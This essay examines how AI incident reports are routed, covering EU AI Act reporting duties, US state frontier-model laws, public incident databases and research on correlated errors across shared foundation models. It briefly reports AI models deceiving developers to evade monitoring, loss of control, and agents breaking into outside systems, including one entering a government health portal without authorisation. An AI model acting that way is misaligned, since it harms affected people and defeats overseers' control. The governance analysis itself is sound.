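# Centralised and federated incident reporting for detecting AI failures across borders

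## Reporting channels and the steps from a failure to a recognised pattern

AI incident reporting means informing a public authority or another outside organisation that an AI system has caused harm. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had incident reporting systems for decades, but such systems are new for AI. It is not yet settled whether reports should go to a national authority in each country, one central body for all countries, or both.

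The choice matters most for failures that share a cause but appear in different places. Many AI products run on a foundation model (a "general-purpose AI model" in EU law), which one company develops and others adapt to their own uses. Hospitals in Lisbon and Warsaw may buy software from different firms without knowing that both products query the same model. If an update to that model introduces a fault, each hospital sees a problem with its own software. Someone has to compare the two reports to find the shared cause, and whether anyone does may depend on the route the reports take.

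### Incidents, correlated failures and signals

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is one in which harm is narrowly avoided. Sources differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly have done so a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and cites an estimate that they occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If the ratio is similar for AI, a system that accepts only reports of actual harm would miss most of the early evidence. The EU AI Act requires reporting for a narrower category, the "serious incident", which covers listed harms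 such as death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of these definitions settles how to count a fault in one model that harms people through many separate products. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. A regulator compensating victims would want to count every case, but an analyst looking for the cause needs to group the cases together.

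Correlated failures are failures at several organisations that occur together because they share a cause, such as one version of a model. Nuclear engineers have long worked with this idea. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, on recording "common-cause failures" starts from two or more components that fail, work badly, or have a defect that would make them fail if called upon. The last condition also applies well to AI. If a company's product runs on the faulty model version but its customers have not yet typed the question that triggers the fault, the company is already part of the correlated failure, and a warning can still help it.

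A signal is a set of reports that suggests a new common cause and justifies investigation. The term comes from drug safety, where the standard definition requires a possible causal link "judged to be of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action" (*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*). Because the threshold is reasonable suspicion, some signals will turn out to be coincidences. A system that never raises a false signal is probably missing real ones.

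### Who can see what

Several parties usually stand between a foundation model and the person it harms. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the user's conversation further shapes the answers. The model provider is the company that develops the model, and the system provider is the company that turns it into a product and sells it. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the product in its own work. One firm can hold more than one of these roles.

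Neumann and Singh argue that each party can generally see only the part it manages, and that typically nobody sees the whole. The model provider may have records of requests from thousands of customers, but the harm happens outside its systems. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a set of reporting criteria and found a class of cases in which the developer could observe the dangerous exchange but not what followed. The deployer learns of the harm, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose, but may not know which model version produced the advice. The system provider knows its own filters and instructions but may miss a change further up the chain. The user sees one answer, which may look reasonable.

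Ordinary software tends to crash or print an error when a part does not fit. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), AI systems instead "fail silently", meaning the product keeps running but returns plausible, worse results. Unless someone keeps a baseline of normal behaviour and a record of which component versions produced each answer, the first evidence of a failure is complaints that build up slowly. Even in commercial cloud services with automatic monitoring, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, according to an analysis cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

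In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. The poll covered consumer products in general. If users of AI products behave similarly, deployers will have most of the information about a failing model, but each will have only part of it.

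A company that both receives complaints about a model and controls the model can still be slow to connect the complaints to a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users of its Claude models began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025. The company opened an investigation only in late August, and eventually found three separate faults in its infrastructure. The first initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The case does not show how long a dangerous failure would take to identify, because the harm here was poor service and three overlapping faults are harder to untangle than one.

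### Four arrangements for reports and data

Under centralised reporting, companies in every jurisdiction send reports directly to one body, which stores and analyses them. Under federated reporting, companies first report to a national or sectoral authority, which may keep the reports, forward them or share them. Under simultaneous filing, one submission reaches the national authority and the central body at the same time. Under distributed analysis, each authority keeps its own data. A coordinating centre sends every authority the same query, and each authority runs it on its own files and returns only the results.

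| Arrangement | Who receives the report first | Who holds the raw data | Who can search all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised reporting | The central body | The central body | The central body |
| Federated reporting | A national or sectoral authority | That authority, and any body to which it forwards the report | Nobody, unless every authority forwards everything to the same place |
| Simultaneous filing | The national authority and the central body together | Both | The central body |
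| Distributed analysis | A national or sectoral authority | Each authority holds its own | Nobody directly; the coordinating centre can query every file and see the totals |

The word "federated" has different meanings in different sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a "federated" framework for AI incidents, in which different agencies adapt a central set of minimum requirements. In health research, the word usually describes distributed analysis. *HEalth Data Research OMOP Network (HERON‐UK)*, for instance, describes "federated analytics" in which hospitals and other data holders run the coordinating centre's code on their own patient records and return only aggregated figures.

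HERON-UK also shows a drawback of that arrangement. To protect patients, its members suppress any count below a local minimum. If ten countries each had three cases of a rare AI failure and suppressed counts below five, the coordinating centre would not see any of the thirty cases. Writing the query also requires someone to suspect the failure first, so the method is better for checking suspected failures than for discovering new ones.

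Where companies file a report, where the data are kept and who makes decisions are three separate choices, although debates about "central" and "national" systems often treat them as one. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples, is a single point of contact for accidents as different as chemical spills and railway collisions. It passes each report to the agency in charge, which makes the decisions. In American aviation, NASA runs the voluntary safety reporting system while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the airlines, so the agency that receives the reports is not the one with the power to punish. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases* describes a European drug safety network with two databases: a central one that is ready for any new study after a single ethics approval, and a distributed one for linked records, which cannot cross national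 borders.

The EU's platform for reporting cyber vulnerabilities and incidents, in operation since 11 September 2026, combines national and central reporting. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a manufacturer files once, and the submission reaches both a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team forwards it to its counterparts in other affected countries. In exceptional circumstances the national team may hold a report back, and ENISA then receives only part of it at first. National market surveillance authorities still enforce the product rules. Under the AI Act, as summarised in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports on high-risk AI systems go to national authorities, while reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises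 such models.

### The steps of detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the first failure to the moment someone recognises the common cause. In that time, someone notices the failure, someone files a report, an official reads it and passes it on, and an analyst matches it with other reports. Issuing a warning then takes further time.

Public health agencies already measure outbreaks in roughly this way. Their "7-1-7" target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. In five countries, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* found median times of 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for response, with bottlenecks most common at local level, including in health facilities. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*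 found that, of 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and the first half of 2025, 85% met the target for detection and 83% for response, but only 73% for notification. The slow step varies from place to place, so someone has to measure it before redesigning the system around it. The comparison with AI is limited because outbreak cases are often concentrated in one town, where a single clinic can spot them. Detecting a scattered AI failure depends on matching reports from different countries, and the 7-1-7 target has no separate step for that.

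A hypothetical example shows which steps the routing of reports can change. A foundation model begins to confuse milligrams with micrograms after an update. Hospitals in Portugal, Poland and Ireland use three different products that run on the model. Day 0 is the day of the first wrong dose.

| Step | National authorities first | One central body |
|---|---|---|
| The first wrong dose occurs | Day 0 | Day 0 |
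| The third hospital notices an error | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| The third hospital files its report | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| An official reads that report | Day 35 | Day 35 |
| National authorities pass their reports on | Day 75 | No such step |
| An analyst matches the three reports | Day 85 | Day 45 |
| A warning goes out | Day 90 | Day 50 |

Routing accounts for 40 days of the difference and none of the first 35 days. The gap depends entirely on how long the national authorities take to pass reports on. It would almost disappear if they did so within a day, and would also disappear if the central body had a 40-day backlog. Filing reports with the national authority and the central body at the same time would give the dates in the right-hand column, provided that someone at the central body reads its copy.

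The contents of the reports can matter more than either route. If the form has no field for the model a product runs on, the central analyst may never connect three reports that are in different languages and concern different companies' products. A Portuguese official who telephones the hospital and then the software company could learn the model version in an afternoon. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a version of this problem: the paths from models with known security weaknesses into other products became visible only after several data sources that nobody had connected before were combined.

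### Late, never, or by someone who cannot act

Detection can go wrong in three ways, which need different remedies. First, someone may see the pattern late, as in the left-hand column above, in which case forwarding reports faster would help.

A pattern of failures may go unnoticed because hospitals do not report, forwarded summaries leave out the detail that links the cases, or each case looks too minor to pursue. Gomez and colleagues found that existing AI frameworks assess incidents one at a time, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to add together related computer incidents with the same root cause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result from the legal texts. In all twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, every reporting duty requires a single actor to report on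 what it controls. No instrument creates a body to assemble the overall picture, so a harm that is visible only in the aggregate "has no addressee". Sending all reports to one place would not change this unless someone also had a duty to compare them.

Someone may see a pattern clearly but have no power over its cause. A deployer can stop using a product but cannot make the model provider fix the model. Public incident databases can publish what they find, but Wei and Heim note that the databases often lack the necessary information and industry cooperation. Pooling more reports does little to solve this problem, which requires a link between whoever sees the pattern and an authority that can order a correction.

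### What national authorities bring

The strongest reason to send reports to national authorities is that they have the power to act. Schwab and colleagues explain that so many countries route AI incidents through existing regulators because those regulators already have powers over the same companies, the companies know how to report to them, and the law already recognises the harm. However, these channels keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious payment may not have to be reported.

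Language and local law also favour national reporting channels. A national official can read the original complaint and judge whether the event broke a national rule on, say, medical liability or employment. Perset and colleagues allow for this in the OECD's design, which uses a common reporting format but lets each country respond as its own law requires. The effect of trust is less clear. A company may speak more freely to a regulator it has dealt with for years than to a distant body. But Wei and Heim observe that agencies without the power to punish tend to earn more trust from those who report, which was part of the reason for giving the aviation scheme to NASA. If so, companies could be least willing to report to the national regulator they know, because it can punish them.

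Most of these reasons support having a national authority read reports, investigate and enforce, but they do not by themselves justify withholding a copy from a central body. National and central reporting conflict where the law forbids the data to leave the country, or where companies would report less if they knew that a second body was reading their reports.

The comparison therefore depends on how much longer it takes to recognise a common cause when reports go to a national authority first, and how often this prevents recognition altogether, given the same failures and the same people noticing them. Any such loss must be weighed against what national authorities gain by drawing out more or better reports. The most informative cases would be those in which several national authorities already held dated reports before anyone compared them, since neither route could have helped where nobody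 had filed a report.

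## What the laws say about where an AI incident report goes

National authorities can only compare reports that they hold, and companies mostly file them because a law requires it. As of December 2026, the EU, China and three American states have passed reporting laws that cover general-purpose AI. Elsewhere, companies mostly face voluntary guidance or older rules written for banks, computer security or personal data. Many of the new duties have not yet taken effect, so the legal texts are better evidence of where legislators wanted reports to go than of how quickly anyone will read them.

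### Two routes in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes hiring tools, credit scoring and AI safety components in products such as lifts. If one of these systems causes a serious incident, its provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider has 15 days from when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several countries. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

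The eleventh paragraph of Article 73 obliges national authorities to "immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident", whether or not they have acted on it, so reports of a failure in five countries should all reach the Commission. The hypothetical timetable in the previous section allowed 40 days for forwarding, and authorities that took "immediately" literally would remove nearly all of that delay. However, the article sets deadlines in days only for companies. It also does not list what the notice must contain and refers instead to the EU's general market surveillance rules, so the notice may not identify the underlying model.

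It is also unclear who should compare the notices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes the first aim of the duty as "an early warning system" that allows market surveillance authorities to "identify potentially harmful patterns". But these authorities are national, and each receives reports only about incidents on its own territory. The draft's section on the Commission's role is one unfinished line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The drafters seem to have wanted the Commission to pass warnings to the other countries but had not worked out how.

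Where a report goes depends on the sector as well as the country. If the AI system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so reports of deaths and injuries follow medical device law. The draft guidance treats banks and operators of critical infrastructure in much the same way, because they already report under other EU laws. Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73. If a model fails in a clinic, a bank and a power company, the reports could therefore go to three kinds of authority within a single country.

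The second route applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate". The law firm act legal quotes this wording in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, adds a staged schedule.

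Article 55 is centralised reporting in the sense used here. The model's developer, which knows the model best, reports to one office for all 27 member states. But the developer has to learn of the harm first, and Article 73 does not require the maker of a hospital product to tell the developer of the underlying model that a patient has died.

### What changed in 2026, and when the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, left Article 73 unchanged but rewrote Article 75. The AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems of the police, border authorities and financial institutions. It has the same authority over AI built into very large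 online platforms and search engines. If a system in either group is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office within the Article 73 deadlines. This authority began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The EU has moved from federated to centralised reporting for companies that build both the model and the product. But vendors that build on another company's model still report to national authorities, and a correlated failure is hardest to recognise when it involves several such vendors.

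Under the new central route, the AI Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a developer has its European office in Dublin and its product injures someone in Warsaw, the Irish authority receives the information, but the same paragraph of the law does not require the Office to send it to the Polish authority. A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's control of breaking the law can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

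Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On the most natural reading, Article 73 will produce few reports, if any, before December 2027, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. The legislators' reasons for the postponement, published by the Council of the EU (2026), include late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities", so some of the offices that should receive the reports were evidently not ready.

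Older products may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer version counts as a significant change. If it does not, an old hiring tool could run on a new, faulty model with no duty to report the results.

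The guidance is late too. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission did not release a draft until 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the drafts, and no final version seems to have followed.

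### Three American states

The American laws regulate developers of "frontier" models, which California's SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and Illinois have followed California closely, but each state chose a different recipient for incident reports.

| Law | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
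| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | 2027 or 2028; accounts differ |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York details come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois recipients from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois start date as 1 January 2028, but Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) gives it as the beginning of 2027.

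Illinois and New York both set a 72-hour deadline, but the clock can start at different moments. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On that wording, a company that takes a month to determine that an incident has occurred would still be on time in New York but probably late in Illinois.

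The definition of a reportable event matters more than either clock. All three states use essentially the same one. Sidhu and colleagues set out its four parts as they appear in SB 53:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
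- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An update that makes a model worse at reading medical notes fits none of these, unless the harm becomes catastrophic. Fischer and Presta conclude that even among the 2026 cases in which agents broke into outside systems, none clearly met the threshold. It is also disputed whether the European definition covered those cases.

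Within their narrow scope, the state laws avoid the European problem of dividing reports by place. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the duties apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. A developer anywhere in the world might therefore send reports on the same event to three state offices, though no federal law clearly requires a fourth report. Each state office would have a fairly complete account from the company that controls the model.

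### China and twenty other jurisdictions

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The American laws have since added mandates, but binding rules remain rare elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws and guidance of twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, up to 30 July 2026. They did not cover the United States or China. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting. Eight jurisdictions had none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none apart from EU law. They say a workable duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are European, and the third covers generative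 AI in Brazilian courts.

Outside the EU, no provider in the sample currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. South Korea has a binding AI statute with its own computing threshold, but the statute creates no reporting channel. The only Korean duty to report AI incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

The duty to notify the Commission is consistent with the study's finding that nobody has to aggregate reports across providers. The Commission will receive notices from every member state, but Article 73 does not require it to compare them with each other or with what model developers send to the AI Office. The closest thing to an aggregation duty that Schwab and colleagues found directs one supervisor to build an overall understanding of the models its licensees use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports.

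### What counts as reportable, and what the forms ask

If an AI assistant recommends a lethal dose and a pharmacist notices before anyone is harmed, the event is a near miss, not a serious incident under the AI Act. No provision in the twenty jurisdictions makes reporting a near miss compulsory. The EU's Code of Practice defines near misses, but a developer reports one only if it judges that the event has materially undermined its safety case for the model, and then only by updating its safety documents. Under the Korean guidelines, a concern that an incident may occur is enough to justify a report. California's clause on deceptive models also covers events before anyone is hurt, but only events of one kind.

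These narrow definitions are reasonable because an authority would be overwhelmed if it received every wrong answer from every chatbot. But they apply to one event at a time, and a correlated failure is dangerous because of the number of events.

The European draft guidance has a similar difficulty with discrimination. Under the guidance, breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only when they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". The vendor of a hiring tool can count the rejected applicants across all its customers, and the total may be large. But if ten vendors use the same model and each has a modest number of victims, perhaps none of them will reach the threshold.

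Only the "widespread infringement" category depends on effects in more than one country, and it is poorly suited to failures in a model that several vendors share. One version of the test requires the same operator to commit the infringement in at least three member states at once. Three vendors that each sell in one country would not meet it, even if the same model misled all their customers, because they are separate operators. The other version requires harm to people in at least two member states besides the one where the act originated or the company is based, and it does not mention a common operator. An authority that reads this version broadly might treat the developer's update as the act. But the two-day deadline would still apply to the vendors of the high-risk products, who may not know that anyone else has a problem.

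Matching reports from different vendors also depends on whether the form asks for the underlying model and its version. The forms and lists of required contents differ on this.

| Form or list | What it asks about the technology |
|---|---|
| EU draft template for high-risk systems | The product's EU database number, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions |
| OECD common framework | How the system is used, its autonomy, and whether several interacting systems took part |
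| CSET proposal | System cards, model cards and datasheets, which are documents that describe a product, its model and its data |
| New York RAISE Act | A short plain statement of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model |

Sidhu and colleagues compare the first three. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the only other items New York requires are the date and the reasons the incident qualifies. The firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a very similar list for Illinois. Both states must also let members of the public file reports, an unusual and useful feature, but someone who has used a chatbot only briefly is unlikely to know its model version.

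Of the four, only the CSET proposal would routinely reveal the underlying model. The EU template identifies the product precisely, so an official looking into a single case could find the vendor and ask which model it uses. But to discover that a German hiring tool and a Polish triage system share a model, someone would have to ask every vendor, and would need a reason to do so. The lack of a model field seems less serious in the American laws because the model's developer files the report, though a developer with several versions in use could still fail to say which one was involved.

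The vendor may not know the answer. The amended Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information the supplier will hand over, but it does not say that the agreement must include notice of each new version. The model's developer may also lack information. According to the New York governor's memo, when an unaffiliated company has modified a frontier model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows.

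### Public databases

Three collections already take in incidents from any country, which makes them centralised in the simplest sense. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository (which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents) accept submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches reputable news media. Schwab and colleagues cite figures showing that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They treat such counts as a sign of a rising trend but not as a complete picture, which seems right, because more press interest in AI would also raise the numbers.

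The databases use different criteria for what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. AIAAIC requires the event to have become public, but potential harm is enough. If an analyst merged the three, some events would be counted three times and others would be missing from one collection because its criteria exclude them.

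Classification is a further obstacle. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes. One sorts incidents by technical cause, another by the kind of harm, and a third by whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intended and when it happened. Sidhu and colleagues see some value in this variety because the schemes answer different questions, but they note that nobody has applied any one scheme to the whole database. The scheme for technical causes includes labels such as "transformer neural network", which would fit nearly every product built on a modern language model, so searching by that label would not separate a faulty model from its competitors.

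The OECD's common reporting framework, which is still voluntary, has 29 criteria and is meant to give countries one format. Its questions about interacting systems could reveal a shared component if the people filing reports answered them well. For now, the public databases are most likely to catch a correlated failure that is dramatic enough for journalists in several countries to write about. They may never include a run of wrong doses in unconnected hospitals.

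### One faulty update in seven places

The following example shows how these rules fit together, and assumes the laws have not changed since December 2026. In March 2029, when all the postponed European duties will apply to the products concerned, a developer updates a foundation model large enough to fall under both Article 55 and the California law. After the update, the model sometimes overlooks the word "not" in long documents.

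A hospital assistant from one vendor, which is legally a medical device, misses notes that patients must not receive penicillin. One patient dies in Portugal and another is seriously injured in Poland. A hiring tool from a second vendor penalises career breaks despite an instruction not to, and employers in Germany and Spain reject large numbers of women who have taken parental leave. The developer's own chatbot tells people they can combine medicines whose leaflets forbid it, and users in Sweden, California and Australia end up in hospital.

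| Case | Who must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistant, Portugal and Poland | The assistant's vendor, under medical device law | The authorities for medical devices | As medical device law provides |
| Hiring tool, Germany and Spain | The tool's vendor | The German and Spanish market surveillance authorities, which must notify the Commission | 15 days after the vendor or employer becomes aware; two days for a widespread infringement |
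| Chatbot, Sweden | The developer, under Article 55 | The AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" | Without undue delay |
| Chatbot, California | Probably nobody | No one | No deadline |
| Chatbot, Australia | Nobody, under AI-specific law | No one | No deadline |

The Californian cases are excluded because bad advice about medicines is not a critical safety incident. The twenty-jurisdiction study found only soft-law guidance on reporting in Australia, but that is likely to change well before 2029. After an OpenAI agent entered a government health portal without authorisation, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. On 10 November, The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,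 create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reported the government's plan to make reporting mandatory. The law has yet to be drafted, so it is unclear whether a law prompted by a cyber incident would cover a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Suppose, in the hiring cases, that a German employer notices on day 40 that its shortlists contain hardly any mothers. Under the draft guidance, the employer must tell the vendor within 24 hours, and if the vendor does not answer within another 24, the employer takes over the duty to report. The law allows 15 days for filing, so either way a report should reach the German authority by day 55. The Commission should receive it soon afterwards if the authority forwards it immediately, as the law requires. These deadlines do not cover the 40 days before the employer noticed the problem.

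The Commission would have the most complete information. It would receive the hiring cases from two national authorities, and its AI Office would hear about the Swedish chatbot users from the developer. But the notices would arrive under different articles, with the hiring notices describing sex discrimination and the chatbot notice describing poisoning. Unless they all named the model and gave the date of the update, an official would have little reason to compare them. The hospital cases would go to the medical device authorities, and the Commission would learn of the Californian and Australian cases only if the developer chose to mention them.

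The developer is the only party that might learn of all seven, through its own users' complaints and what its customers pass on. It could also compare the dates with its record of updates in an afternoon. But it decides how hard to look and, within the definitions, what to report. The system would work much better if the developer also sold the hiring tool, because the hiring incidents would then go directly to the AI Office under the new Article 75, and one office would hold both the hiring and chatbot reports.

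If the same update had gone out in December 2026, the hiring tool would probably not yet count as high-risk. The hospital's vendor would still have duties under medical device law, but the developer's report to the AI Office would be the only one any AI law required.

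## Experiments and engineering reports on failures of a shared model

The faulty update in the last example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, and developers have published accounts of faults in their own services. This work gives good reason to expect that a fault in one foundation model will reach many deployers at once, though it may look different at each. This expectation still rests partly on inference, because none of this work traces a single faulty update through products from several companies.

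### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. Employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse choices as a group, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method, because they lose the independent judgements that would correct its mistakes.

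*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, are more likely to give the same people bad outcomes. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the model to each task, so two products built on the same model may not share all of its failures.

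Some later work suggests that monoculture may be less harmful than its critics fear. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market. Even if a society is better off with one accurate model, it still needs to find out quickly when that model goes wrong.

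The best evidence from systems in real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the vendor's scoring models, 42 were used by more than one company. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment with 108 large American employers, which probably did not share one vendor, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

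No single employer could have found this pattern, because each saw only its own applicants. The researchers needed the vendor's records, which identified the same person across employers. They also found that averages over the whole dataset hid discrimination. Across all positions together, the selection rate for Black applicants was at least four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, which meets the American rule of thumb. But about 11% of individual positions failed that test by a statistically significant margin. Anyone who pools incident reports would similarly have to separate them by product. The pymetrics models were small classifiers, not foundation models, so the study supports the general idea of correlated failure more than any estimate of its size.

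### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often foundation models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two good models agree mostly because both are right, so the researchers compared each pair only on questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

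Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on the first leaderboard, raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Individual pairs of models are more informative for incident reporting. A Meta model that handles images and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This pair is probably the study's closest equivalent to two products built on one model, and the result suggests that adaptation can leave nearly all errors in place. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Comparing mistakes can evidently raise suspicions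 of an undocumented common origin.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen its interviewees at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

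Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the same problem affects the leaderboard results. When a question is so hard that most models get it wrong, two models can both fail it without having anything in common. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

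In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and the correlation almost vanished. It returned as they added other companies' models. When all the models were similar, the method had attributed their shared weaknesses to the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure in the groups of models where it is present.

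If every triage product on a market runs on one model, an incident analyst could mistake a blind spot in the model for a difficult type of patient. To tell the two apart, the analyst would need results from products that run on other models, and an authority in a small country may have none. On the larger leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found clusters of models that seemed to follow common developers or model families, and they accept that some monoculture exists there. The figures from Kim and colleagues are probably best read as an upper estimate of how much different companies' models fail together because of the models themselves.

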